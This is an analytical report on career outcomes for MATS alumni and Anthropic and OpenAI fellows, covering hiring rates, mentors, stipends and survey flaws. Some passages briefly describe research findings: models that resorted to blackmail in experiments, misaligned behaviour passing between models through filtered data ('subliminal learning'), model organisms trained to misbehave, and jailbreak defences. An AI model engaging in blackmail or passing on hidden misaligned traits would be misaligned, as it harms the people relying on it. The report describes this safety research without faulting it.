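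The row for cohort 8.1 is the clearest sign of a problem. Its 18 people were in the extension that followed the summer 2025 program, and at the time of the survey they were just starting several more months of research with MATS. It isn't credible that all of them were also employed by frontier labs.

The 5.1 row is also suspicious. It covers the spring 2024 extension, and MATS could trace only one of that extension's 18 people to a frontier lab, in a role outside safety. It is possible but very unlikely that labs hired all four people in the row within the following year and that all four then answered the survey.

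The two columns also overlap far too much to be a simple record of employers. They imply that about 101 of the 106 respondents were at AI safety organizations and 86 were at frontier labs, so at least 81 must be in both groups. Someone on a lab's safety team could reasonably be counted in both, but that would put at least three-quarters of the respondents on such teams, including people still in the extension.

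The table doesn't define "frontier lab". The column may record a looser connection to a lab, such as working with a mentor there, or it may be a coding mistake. Blank answers can't explain the high numbers, because the analyst counted them as no, which would lower the percentages. In the written summary, the analyst also put 50 to 80 percent or more of respondents at AI safety organizations, but every row of the table is above 80 percent.

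Even a well-defined column would describe only the alumni who replied. The analyst warns that respondents lean heavily toward engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper limit on what MATS achieves. The groups are also small. In cohort 5.0, for example, one person more or less changes the result by 17 percentage points.

### Eight safety jobs for each capabilities job

The latest figure on capabilities work is much less flattering to MATS than the 1.4 percent from 2024. A 2026 comment in an online discussion, citing long-term career data, puts the ratio of alumni in safety roles to alumni in capabilities roles at 8 to 1. The writer is probably Ryan Kidd, because he calls MATS alumni "our alumni" and appears to be updating Kidd's earlier argument about how many capabilities researchers a program could produce before it did more harm than good.

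An 8 to 1 ratio of safety to capabilities roles means that one in nine people in those roles (11 percent) works on capabilities, not one in eight. The share of all alumni is lower because some are in neither kind of role. If the safety side of the ratio is the 80 percent that MATS advertises, then 10 percent of alumni work on capabilities and the remaining 10 percent do something else. If the ratio leaves out independent researchers, the capabilities share would be smaller.

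The ratio of alumni working in alignment to those in capabilities was far higher in the 2024 survey. It was about 35 to 1 among people with jobs or internships, and 56 to 1 with independent researchers included. Adding the two late respondents to the capabilities side lowers the first ratio to about 12 to 1.

Alumni may have moved into capabilities work later in their careers. The career data may also include people who didn't answer the 2024 survey, or MATS may now define capabilities roles more broadly. The comment includes no definition and no count of people, so there is no way to choose between these explanations. The 8 to 1 figure is still the better guide to the present because it is newer and based on careers followed over time. Quoting 1.4 percent as MATS's current rate probably understates it by a wide margin.

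In reply to a reader's question, Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 percent of the profiles from all nine fellowships, worked at frontier labs but not explicitly on safety teams. Even if all of them had come from MATS, they would make up about 14 percent of its 218 profiles. They don't necessarily all do capabilities work, since labs also employ people in policy, security and operations, and the estimate leaves out capabilities jobs at other companies. These numbers are consistent with a capabilities share of around 10 percent but don't establish it.

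### The share at frontier labs

MATS's public figures don't show what share of its alumni work at frontier labs, or how that share divides among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. MATS promised a breakdown by employer in 2024, but its later announcements give only the combined total of more than 200 people. Nathan Labenz, introducing an interview with Kidd in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, said alumni work at nearly every AI safety organization a listener could name. That description doesn't indicate how many work at any one organization. Labenz is a personal donor to MATS, which sponsors the podcast.

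Clay found that most of the alumni working in AI safety were at nonprofits. If that were also true of the 80 percent of MATS alumni working in AI safety, less than 40 percent of all MATS alumni would have safety jobs at frontier labs, other companies, governments and universities combined. As a rough estimate, the share on the labs' safety teams would then be well under 40 percent.

This upper limit is weak because about two-thirds of Clay's profiles came from other fellowships, several of which train people for policy or journalism. MATS mainly trains technical researchers, and many of its mentors work at labs, so a larger share of its alumni could easily work there too. That share could plausibly be higher than Clay's data suggest, but not as high as the 81 percent from the 2025 survey.

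There is no useful lower limit on the percentage either. The only group for which MATS compared plans with results had one known lab employee among 18 people as of late 2024, before many of the later cohorts had started. Counting alumni whose move to a particular lab is on record can, however, establish a minimum number of people.

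## Which mentors and labs took MATS fellows

No public table appears to rank MATS mentors, or the labs they work for, by how many of their fellows went on to lab jobs. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists questions he hoped other people would use his data to answer, including which fellowships lead to which top labs.

The answer therefore has to come from named cases and mentors' own counts, both of which overrepresent mentors who publicize what their former fellows are doing. MATS's records of individual alumni also have gaps. On its *Kai Fronsdal* page, about a summer 2024 fellow, someone wrote that he published a project at Anthropic, then added, "Not sure if he works there."

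Most of the cases below come from MATS's homepage, where alumni recommend the program.

| Fellow | MATS mentor | Later employer |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conmy | Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind (Nanda's team), then Anthropic |
| Josh Engels | Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind (Nanda's team) |
| Joseph Bloom | Neel Nanda | UK AI Security Institute |
| Johannes Treutlein | Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI | Anthropic (Hubinger's team) |
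| Nina Panickssery | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Evan Hubinger | Apollo Research |
| Jesse Hoogland | Evan Hubinger | Timaeus |
| Dan Valentine | "Ethan", almost certainly Ethan Perez, Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Sara Price | Not named | Anthropic |

Five of the eight fellows with a named mentor joined the lab where that mentor was working when they joined. These cases are the easiest to find, so five in eight isn't a placement rate, but it suggests that a fellow's choice of mentor affects which lab they end up at. Something similar happens at nonprofits. Thomas Larsen's second MATS mentor was Nate Soares of MIRI, and Larsen continued his MATS work there before leaving to found a policy group.

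### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Applicants to his stream spend 12 to 20 hours on a research problem of their choice and send him a write-up. The few who get through the online exploration phase work in pairs. Each pair writes a paper, and Nanda gives each pair an hour and a half of his time a week.

In August 2025, Nanda said he had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Seven of his former fellows were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, and two others led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute.

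Nanda counted seven of the 50, or 14 percent, as doing interpretability at frontier labs. The share with any job at those labs could be higher. The 50 also probably include his eight fellows from that summer, who had had little time to look for jobs. Without them, the rate is 7 out of 42, or 17 percent. That is far below the 75 percent of pre-2026 alumni who, according to MATS, now work in AI safety or security, but Nanda's figure covers only one research field at a handful of companies.

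When MATS advertised its summer 2026 program, it said Nanda had worked with about 60 fellows, which fits one more cohort of roughly the usual size. It gave no new count of lab jobs. Dividing the earlier count of seven by 60 gives 12 percent, which understates the share if labs have hired any of these fellows since August 2025.

Nanda has hired from his own stream. Conmy and Engels are among his seven coauthors on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which describes his team's change of strategy. Another coauthor, Bilal Chughtai, is probably also a former trainee, since MATS lists a paper he wrote with Nanda as work from its summer 2022 cohort.

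MATS may not have made much difference to whether Conmy and Engels got lab jobs. According to Nanda, both already had several very good interpretability papers when they joined his stream, though they told him he still added a fair amount. But five of the eight fellows in his summer 2025 cohort started with little experience in the field.

At Google DeepMind, Conmy was one of the main engineers who first added probes to deployed versions of Gemini, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, for instance to detect misuse. By 2025 he was leading the applied interpretability team under Nanda, and he had his own MATS stream for summer 2026.

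In June 2026 Conmy announced that he was moving to Anthropic. He pointed to the research in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues including Hubinger and Price. The paper follows up on the experiments where models resorted to blackmail.

Conmy was one of several people to leave Google DeepMind that month. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic, as Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Conmy had an established research record by then, so MATS probably had much less to do with his second lab job than with his first. A ranking of labs would also depend on its date, because Conmy would have counted toward Google DeepMind's total in May and Anthropic's by the end of the summer. His move would not have changed Nanda's count of seven.

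### Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic

Hubinger was MATS's first mentor and has the most alumni in the table. In his talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he describes the team he leads there and mentions a member called Johannes, presumably Treutlein, who works on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic.

The alumnus in MATS's 2024 survey who was about to join Hubinger's team planned to work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior. The alumnus wanted to contribute directly to alignment research, get engineering experience at a frontier lab and build up savings.

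This alumnus may be Treutlein rather than an additional hire. The alumnus planned to pause a PhD and start at Anthropic in June, and Treutlein began a PhD after MATS and joined Anthropic in 2024. Based on the public record, at least two of Hubinger's fellows went to Anthropic, Treutlein and Panickssery, and possibly a third.

Hubinger's other two fellows in the table went on to run new research organizations. Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. The program let Apollo's founders get to know each other and their research before committing to anything. Fellows in a lab mentor's stream can therefore go on to start independent organizations as well as join labs.

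Fellows in Perez's early stream looked for new ways language models could be misaligned and ways to demonstrate those failures. At the time he led a team at Anthropic that developed model organisms, according to MATS's *Aligning Language Models*, so his fellows were working on much the same problems as his colleagues.

Valentine's lab mentor, whom he identifies only as "Ethan", advised the fellows on the direction of their research, got them access to more models and a large computing budget, and introduced them to people, some of whom became collaborators. Valentine now works at Anthropic on alignment, including scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check.

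### Sara Price and the spring 2024 extension

MATS's report on the spring 2024 extension quotes a Sara Price, who is almost certainly the person who now leads Alignment Training at Anthropic. In an older MATS profile, *Sara Price*, she writes that she switched to alignment at the beginning of 2024 while taking part in MATS, which matches the cohort that started that January and entered the extension in April. The profile also lists Anthropic as her employer and places her in the company's MATS stream. MATS's newer page on the stream's mentors gives her current role.

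MATS's follow-up in December 2024 found only one of the extension's fellows at a frontier lab, in a role outside safety. Price either didn't take part or was doing something else at the time. She may still have been working independently. Her older profile lists Anthropic at the top but describes her as an independent researcher in the text, so she probably wrote the text before she got the job.

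The follow-up missed a fellow who went on to lead a safety team at a frontier lab. Her case shows that five months was too soon to conclude that nobody from the group would reach a lab's safety team, though one person out of 36 isn't enough to show that the extension was a reliable route to a lab. Bloom, who was in the same winter cohort, now heads the model transparency team at the AI Security Institute.

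### Why a lab mentor is also a recruiter

Some mentors hire their fellows directly. MATS found that the number of fellows who saw funding as an obstacle to their careers rose during the winter 2023–24 program, after falling during the previous summer's program. MATS suggested this was because fewer mentors had hired their fellows immediately after the winter program.

Mentors also have a reason to use the program to find colleagues, since a good hire can make up for the time that mentoring takes from their own projects. In the same winter cohort, 95 percent of mentors said that taking on one more fellow would have left them less time for those projects.

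After months of supervised work, a lab mentor knows far more about a fellow than an interviewer would, including how they choose experiments and what they do when a project fails. Perez also got written reports in autumn 2023, when MATS tried out research managers on his stream. A MATS staff member met each of his fellows every week and summarized their progress and problems for him.

When a mentor recommends a fellow, colleagues at the lab can use what they know of the mentor to decide how much weight to give the recommendation. An applicant from outside the field may have an equally enthusiastic reference from a professor nobody on the team has met, which is harder to judge.

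The fellow's project is also often close to the team's own work. During 2025, Nanda's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to looking for interpretability methods that solve practical safety problems. His summer 2026 stream followed this approach, with projects such as detecting deception or stopping models from recognizing when they are being tested. Someone who has spent months on such a project would need less training to join the team. MATS tells applicants to its empirical track that the intended audience for their work includes safety teams at frontier labs.

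Even so, a mentor's good opinion often doesn't lead to a job. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, mentors thought that 23 of the 56 fellows they assessed, or 41 percent, could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one. Of the 18 people reached in the December follow-up, none was on such a team. The two groups only partly overlap and the year wasn't quite over, so this isn't a direct test of the mentors' predictions. But the gap is large enough to suggest mentors were too optimistic or suitable fellows outnumbered the openings.

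Lab mentors may also attract somewhat different people. Ryan Kidd reported that lab mentors in the same cohort rated their fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk at 7.3 out of 10 on average, and other mentors rated theirs at 8.0. A score of 5 meant that the fellow might switch focus entirely if safety work became too inconvenient. Of the fellows who scored 5 or lower, 63 percent had a lab mentor, compared with 27 percent of the rest.

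Kidd thought lab mentors probably both marked more strictly and had more fellows with low commitment. The numbers are too small to separate the two explanations. Only about 15 percent of fellows scored 5 or lower, so the 63 percent is probably five people out of eight.

### Which employers fellows wanted to meet

Before a career fair that winter, MATS asked fellows which organizations they most wanted to see there. The 23 who answered, out of 63 in the cohort, put Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI at the top.

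In an online discussion of the survey, Nanda called this preference reasonable because 44 percent of the fellows were working on interpretability and the labs had some of the best teams for it. An AI policy researcher replied that MATS had partly created the preference by choosing both the mentors and the fellows. Both can be right, because if MATS chooses many interpretability mentors, it will train many people whose skills the labs want, and those people will be interested in the labs.

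However, the survey is weak evidence of what fellows planned to do. Kidd pointed out that fellows were answering a question about which organizations should attend the fair, so their answers couldn't show much about who wanted to start a new one. Some fellows may also have wanted to talk to Anthropic or OpenAI out of curiosity, and nearly two thirds of the cohort didn't answer.

### How mentors and research topics are spread in 2026

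MATS has broadened its research since then. In winter 2023–24, 44 percent of fellows' research was on interpretability, 18 percent on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, and 17 percent on oversight and control. For the following summer, MATS planned to reduce interpretability to 35 percent and raise oversight and control to 27 percent. It now has seven tracks, and it ran two of them for the first time in autumn 2026, one on biosecurity and one on founding organizations and building the field. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page lists streams on protective equipment against engineered pathogens, pandemic modeling and AI forecasting. Fellows in these streams have less obvious reason to join a frontier lab.

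For winter 2027, MATS lists mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and ARC (the Alignment Research Center), but doesn't say how many fellows each organization will take. Counting each organization's mentors wouldn't show this, because some mentors take many more fellows than others. In winter 2023–24, Nanda had 10 of the 63 fellows, while the average per mentor was about three.

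Kidd's figures on commitment suggest that roughly 32 percent of fellows that winter had lab mentors (63 percent of the lowest-rated 15 percent and 27 percent of the other 85 percent). The share may be quite different now that MATS has more tracks and several lab researchers run a stream together.

That joint stream is the megastream, which MATS renamed the "Anthropic Stream" for autumn 2026. Applicants submit one application, which all of the stream's mentors can consider. In the summer, MATS named "Ethan" and "Evan" (evidently Perez and Hubinger) and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris among the researchers who might pitch projects. In its autumn description, MATS calls the group "Anthropic mentors" and no longer mentions pitches from Redwood or OpenAI staff.

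MATS says people from this stream often go on to long-term safety research jobs at places such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI. It used the same wording in the summer and the autumn, without numbers, so we can't tell whether the change of mentors has affected where people go. The joint stream also makes it harder to credit a hire to one mentor, because a project can have a primary mentor and several co-mentors, any of whom might recommend the fellow.

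Some of the people who choose and supervise fellows were once fellows. Panickssery has mentored several groups in MATS and SPAR since joining Anthropic, and Price mentors in the Anthropic stream. Anthropic also names both as potential mentors for its own fellowship. Former fellows who return as lab mentors create new places in MATS tied to their lab's research, and alumni outside the labs do the same for their own organizations. Hoogland, now at Timaeus, was a MATS mentor in winter 2023–24, a year after he was a fellow.

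## The Anthropic Fellows Program and Residency

Anthropic offers newcomers in its Fellows Program a choice of its research problems and hires many of the fellows afterward. The program is less than two years old but has changed so much that figures for the first fellows are a poor guide to recent ones.

### From 15 fellows to more than 200

For its pilot, Anthropic mainly wanted mid-career technical professionals. It hoped each of the 10 to 15 fellows would be first author or joint first author of a paper by the end of the six months. It would accept people with other commitments, such as coursework, as long as they could work 40 hours a week on the fellowship. It hadn't yet decided whether to run a second cohort.

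Anthropic shortened the basic placement after the pilot. In August 2025, it asked applicants to be available for at least two months and ideally six. According to its advertisement for someone to run the program, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program Lead, Alignment Science*, fellows started with about two months, and Anthropic could extend that by four more depending on their progress and performance. The company could therefore end a placement that wasn't working much earlier than under the pilot's terms.

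For 2026, Anthropic settled on a four-month program with a possible extension. It scheduled overlapping cohorts to start in May, July and early autumn, and in January 2027. In 2025, it had described the program as running twice a year.

Anthropic doesn't break down its total of more than 200 participants by cohort, but cleverhack cites an estimated acceptance rate of 1.6 percent on more than 2,000 applications, or a little over 30 places. If those applications were for a single round, that round was at least twice as large as the pilot.

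Joe Benton, who led the Fellows Program, left Anthropic in 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do and how dangerous they might be. MATS's *Joe Benton* page still lists him on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, so counts of lab mentors based on MATS's profiles may include people who have since left those labs.

### How a placement works

Constellation, the Berkeley research center, handles applications and interviews for Anthropic and runs the Berkeley office where many fellows work. A second shared office is in London. Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research. Anthropic requires fluency in Python but not a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. Past fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity as well as computer science.

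Fellows must live in the US, the UK or Canada during the program and already have the right to work there full-time, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them. It does sponsor visas for permanent staff and keeps an immigration lawyer to help. Someone without that right may therefore be eligible for a job at Anthropic but not for the fellowship that often leads to one.

After hearing the pitches and choosing a project, fellows work closely with the mentor who proposed it. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, the possible mentors included Jan Leike, Sam Bowman, Nicholas Carlini and Ethan Perez. The topics ranged from scalable oversight to AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems might have interests that deserve protection. Fellows can shape a project, but it starts from a question Anthropic already wants answered. That limits their freedom, though a newcomer who has never picked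 a research question may welcome that.

Fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, so outsiders can repeat their experiments and Anthropic can let fellows publish without exposing its internal systems. A mentor therefore sees how a fellow designs and runs experiments but learns less about how the fellow would handle Anthropic's own code and unreleased models, which is a drawback for hiring.

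Built In reported a stipend of $3,850 a week for the cohort due to start in early autumn 2026. University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists the same amount for the US, £2,310 for the UK and 4,300 Canadian dollars for Canada. The US stipend comes to about $65,000 over four months, equivalent to about $200,000 a year. This is more than twice what MATS offers for winter 2027, although MATS also provides housing. Anthropic adds about $15,000 a month for computing, which brings the total to roughly $125,000 per US fellow, excluding office space and mentors' time.

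### What the fellows produced

Anthropic gets research from the program as well as recruits. For example, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student developed the same preference, although the numbers contained no reference to owls. Misaligned behavior also passed from teacher to student, even after the data was carefully filtered, but only when both came from the same base model. A developer who trains one model on another's output could therefore pass on a fault without being able to find it by inspecting the data.

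Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, supervised by Carlini and Alwin Peng, built AI agents that found flaws worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on a method for tracing some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and released it for other researchers to use.

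Anthropic has used some of the fellows' work in its own safeguards. One fellow developed a method that uses only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Anthropic calls this method a key component of the protections it applies at ASL-3, a stricter safety level for its more capable models.

The share of fellows who publish appears to have fallen. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that 80 percent of its first cohort had published their work as a paper, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship* (2025). In its job posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic put the share at over 80 percent for its "previous cohorts". In a later version, which the University of Chicago reproduces, Anthropic gives the 80 percent figure for "one of our earlier cohorts", which suggests that other cohorts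 had not done as well. For the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic gives a figure of over 65 percent for fellows in general.

Timing may explain part of the fall. Anthropic doesn't limit the 65 percent to fellows who have finished, and a paper can take months to appear after the research ends. Fellows who started in July 2026 or later had little chance of publishing anything before Anthropic wrote the announcement. But the new figure counts "published work", which could include a software tool or a blog post, while the older figures counted papers. If Anthropic still counted only papers, the share might be lower than 65 percent.

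### How many fellows Anthropic hired

Anthropic has made at least four different claims about how many fellows it hires. They are easy to mix up because three of them involve a number close to 40 percent.

| When | Fellows counted | Outcome counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First cohort | "joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety" | Over 40% |
| By January 2026 | "previous cohorts" | "received a full-time offer" | Over 40% |
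| Spring 2026 | Previous cohorts | Full-time offers | 25–50% |
| Autumn 2026 | "past cohorts" | "joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety" | Over 35% |

Anthropic made the first claim on its X account on December 11, 2025, writing that 40 percent of the first cohort had joined full-time. Blockchain.News recorded the post. The fuller wording in the table comes from Anthropic's announcement for the May and July 2026 cohorts, which now circulates in reposts. The company's current announcement contains almost the same sentence, but gives the figure as 35 percent of "past cohorts" instead of 40 percent of the first cohort. Anthropic probably edited the sentence when it updated the page, which would explain why the older claim is now hard to find on its website.

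If the first cohort was the planned size, 40 percent of it was only four to six people, and one more or one fewer hire would have changed the rate by seven to ten percentage points. The people Anthropic picked for the small pilot may also have been unusually strong, or unusually well known to their mentors, so there was little reason to expect the same rate from the next 200 fellows.

#### Offers and hires

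The January 2026 figure is for offers, which some people turn down. A fellow might prefer a PhD, a startup or a job at another lab. Anthropic also promised only a "full-time offer", without saying that the job would be in safety. So the share of fellows with offers will normally be higher than the share who join, and higher still than the share who join to work on safety.

Both "over 40 percent" claims could be accurate, perhaps because nearly everyone with an offer accepted it or because the first cohort received more offers than the next. But a reader who treats them as the same claim will conclude that Anthropic hired over 40 percent of fellows across several cohorts, which it hasn't claimed.

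By spring 2026, Anthropic had replaced the 40 percent figure in its job posting with a range of 25 to 50 percent, which Built In repeated. The range most likely reflects differences between cohorts, with about a quarter of fellows receiving offers in the least successful cohort and about half in the most successful. If so, at most about a quarter of the least successful cohort joined Anthropic. The range is more useful to applicants than an average because it shows that their chances depend on when they apply, perhaps because the number of open jobs varies by cohort.

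#### Why 35 percent of 200 is not a headcount

Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 that 200 people had taken part in the program and that 35 percent of fellows in past cohorts had joined its staff. The two figures cover different groups, so they don't show that Anthropic has hired 70 fellows for safety work. When Anthropic wrote the announcement, before an application deadline of October 18, the July cohort still had weeks to go and the autumn one had barely started, so few people from either could have joined the staff.

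If those two cohorts had 80 fellows between them, 120 people would have finished, and 35 percent of 120 is 42. If they had 40, 160 would have finished, and the result would be 56. Anthropic hasn't published the cohort sizes, so the figures support only a rough estimate that it has probably hired several dozen fellows to work on safety. The 35 percent covers only safety jobs, so any fellows who joined Anthropic in other roles would be additional.

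The drop from 40 to 35 percent isn't good evidence that the fellowship has become a weaker route to a job, because later fellows have had less time to be hired and some may have been on tracks outside safety. The number of people hired has almost certainly grown, since the lower rate applies to a much larger group.

Anthropic adds that it has "supported many more fellows" to work full-time on safety at other organizations. It gives no number, and "many more" may mean either "many others" or more than the number who joined Anthropic. Only the second reading would imply that over 70 percent of fellows ended up in safety jobs, so it is safer not to draw conclusions from the phrase.

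#### How much Anthropic relies on fellowships

To judge how important the program is to Anthropic's safety teams, one would need the share of new staff who had been fellows, which a conversion rate doesn't show. Anthropic gave a rough version of that share in the 2025 advertisement that Longterm Wiki preserves, where it wrote that "Anthropic Fellows and similar programs" had recently led to a majority of its Alignment Science team's research papers and new hires.

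If that is right, a typical recruit to the team in 2025 had already done a fellowship or similar program. But Anthropic gave no numbers, and it had a reason to stress the program's importance because it was trying to recruit someone to run it. "Similar programs" presumably includes MATS, so the claim isn't about the Fellows Program alone. Someone who did both before joining Anthropic could count toward both programs' success rates.

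### Beyond safety research

The pilot covered only safety research. Anthropic added a security track for the cohorts that started in May and July 2026. It wanted these fellows to speed up the use of AI to defend code and infrastructure, and it looked for people who had hunted for software vulnerabilities or tested systems by attacking them. The two tracks ran in partnership, and applicants had to choose one.

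By September 2026 there were five tracks, which USC Viterbi listed for students thinking of applying for January:

- AI safety
- AI security
- machine learning systems and performance
- reinforcement learning
- the Anthropic Institute, for economics and policy

The two middle tracks on the list are the furthest from the original purpose. Work on systems and performance usually makes models faster or cheaper to train and run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Safety researchers use it to shape a model's behavior, but labs also use it to make models better at programming and mathematics. A fellow on either track could do research that helps safety, but you can't tell from the track's name whether they will.

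Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes a separate fellowship for philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy researchers. For four months from January 2027, these fellows are to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities" in their own fields. For example, a philosopher might write difficult ethical cases, and an economist modeling problems with known answers. Some will also build reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks for training and testing a model.

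Most of this is capabilities work, since its main purpose is to make Claude better at hard reasoning. But AI safety is one of the subjects where Anthropic wants its models to have better judgment, so some of the benefit could go to safety research. The terms also differ from those of a safety fellowship. Conceptual reasoning fellows use Anthropic's internal evaluation tools and earn $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months, about one and a half to two and a half times as much as a safety fellow in the US. An outside company is their legal employer. They must have a PhD, be finishing one, or have equivalent research experience.

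#### How Anthropic describes the people it wants

Anthropic has changed its description of the program as the program's scope has changed. In its early 2026 posting for the safety track, Anthropic described the program as "designed to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". For the security track, it referred to security and safety research instead. By mid-year the general description, as reproduced by the University of Chicago, was "designed to foster AI research and engineering talent", with no mention of safety.

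Anthropic has changed how it describes the motives it wants in applicants more than once. For the pilot, it asked for a genuine commitment to, or interest in, developing safe and beneficial AI. In August 2025 and again in early 2026, it wanted people who were "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems", a phrase much closer to how effective altruists tend to describe the problem. The listing for its new Residency in autumn 2026 went back to making AI safe and beneficial for society. Since the pilot had used similarly mild language, dropping the reference to catastrophic risks doesn't in itself show that Anthropic cares less about motives. In September 2026, USC Viterbi was still telling students that Anthropic's mission was to reduce potentially catastrophic consequences.

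In early 2026, Anthropic also looked for fellows who were excited to move into full-time safety research and interested in a job at the company. Many of the people it selected were therefore already hoping for the outcome that the conversion rate measures. In its advertisement for conceptual reasoning fellows, Anthropic asks for excitement about AI's potential to reason well about hard questions, but not for interest in full-time safety research or a job at the company. Some of those fellows will presumably go back to their universities.

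The title "Anthropic fellow" no longer reliably identifies people likely to join a safety team. It is still a fairly good indicator for people on the safety track, and probably for many on the security track. For the other tracks, one would need to know the project and the job that followed. Anthropic now also uses the word "fellow" outside research. Its *Claude Corps* places fellows with nonprofits such as the YMCA of Greater Charlotte, and is open to any adult with less than two years of full-time work experience. Its first cohort has room for 100 people, so a search for "Anthropic fellows" on a site like LinkedIn will soon turn up many who never did AI research.

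The new tracks also make the hiring figures harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 200 participants include people from every track. If the total includes reinforcement learning or systems fellows whom Anthropic hired to work in those areas, they lower the share of participants who joined for safety work. Separate hiring rates for each track would remove this ambiguity.

### The Residency for senior people

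The Fellows Program suits people who can live on its stipend and are willing to start as beginners. In autumn 2026, Anthropic opened applications for a Residency with higher pay and a shorter minimum stay, intended for people with more to give up, such as tenured professors and technology company founders.

In an older posting, *Resident*, Anthropic invited people from other fields to spend 6 to 12 months becoming machine learning researchers. It expected applicants to have significant experience in research or software engineering, some grounding in deep learning, and concern for how the technology affects society, and wanted them to be open to a permanent job if the placement went well. It also hoped they would have interests such as safety, large models, and scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power.

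The new version is for people who have already led ambitious technical work. Anthropic argues that as models improve, setting a research agenda and judging what is worth doing are increasingly the most important skills in AI research. It says senior people in quantitative fields often have these skills and lack only an understanding of frontier AI. The argument is more plausible now that AI agents do much of the coding, because a resident who programs slowly can hand more of that work to a model.

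Residents will start with problems that Anthropic researchers have outlined and matched to their interests, and will meet regularly with a mentor. The program sets aside time for self-study and talks on modern machine learning and safety research. Someone who stays for only six weeks may spend much of the placement catching up, so Anthropic may learn more about their judgment from discussions than from finished research.

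Placements last six weeks, three months or six months. Pay is $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which comes to about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks and $175,000 to $250,000 for six months. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) summarizes the British listing, which gives an annual rate of £265,000 to £375,000. Residents will use frontier models and have their own computing budget. Anthropic prefers them to work from its San Francisco offices but allows remote work, especially for short stays. A professor could fit the shortest placement into a summer without resigning, so both sides could find out whether a bigger move makes sense before committing to one.

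The possible mentors include Sara Price, Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger, who all lead safety teams, and Anthropic addresses the announcement to people who want to move into work on making AI safe and beneficial. But Jobmeerkat lists teams for machine learning systems and reinforcement learning as well as alignment and security. Anthropic also says it wants every resident to be able to continue in full-time AI research by the end, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere", an aim broader than safety that could include improving Claude's training or joining a rival lab's capabilities team.

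Applications for this round closed on November 22, 2026, so there are no results yet. When Anthropic publishes a conversion rate for residents, it won't be directly comparable with the one for fellows. A six-week resident with a university post to return to may never have wanted a permanent job, while Anthropic told its early 2026 fellows that it was looking for people who wanted one.

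## OpenAI's Scholars, Residency and Safety Fellowship

OpenAI spent eight years training newcomers for whatever its research teams were working on, and opened its first program specifically for safety in 2026. Even so, some people from the earlier programs joined its safety teams. Anthropic, by contrast, started with a fellowship for safety research and later widened it to other subjects.

### Scholars and Fellows

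OpenAI said that more than 700 people applied for the eight places in its first Scholars class in 2018, so about 1 percent got in. The scholars blogged weekly about what they were learning, and their early posts covered standard machine learning topics such as audio classification.

The Fellows program was closer to a job trial. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) announced a paid six-month apprenticeship for up to six people. Fellows would spend the first two months following a curriculum and writing a research proposal, then four months carrying it out within a research team. The suggested topics included robotics and generative models but not safety. OpenAI gave priority to applicants who could join full-time afterward.

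OpenAI hired "a number of" the six fellows from summer 2018 and, according to OpenAI (2019), all six from the next round. That 100 percent conversion rate covers only six people, and OpenAI had favored applicants who were free to stay. The fellows did general research. Yilun Du, for instance, who was in the summer group, worked on making a type of generative model easier to train.

Safety was one of eight topics that OpenAI (2021) listed for that year's nine scholars. Another was summarization from human feedback, which uses a training method that alignment researchers also study.

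When OpenAI launched the Residency, it quoted two people who had been both scholars and fellows, one of whom was joining a safety team. Christine McLeavey had spent a year teaching herself from online courses before she became a scholar in 2018, and called the program "my foot in the door". She worked on MuseNet, a model that generates music, and went on to manage the Multimodal team, which mainly does capabilities work. Jonathan Ward, who was about to return to OpenAI as a researcher on its Alignment team, said that having a mentor and access to OpenAI's tools had helped him get to interesting research questions faster.

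OpenAI also wrote that it had hired more than 20 people full-time through its mentorship programs in three years, and that they made up one in six of its technical staff. It didn't say how many trainees it hadn't hired, so we can't calculate the share who got jobs, but the programs were clearly an important source of staff while the company was small.

### Six months on a research team

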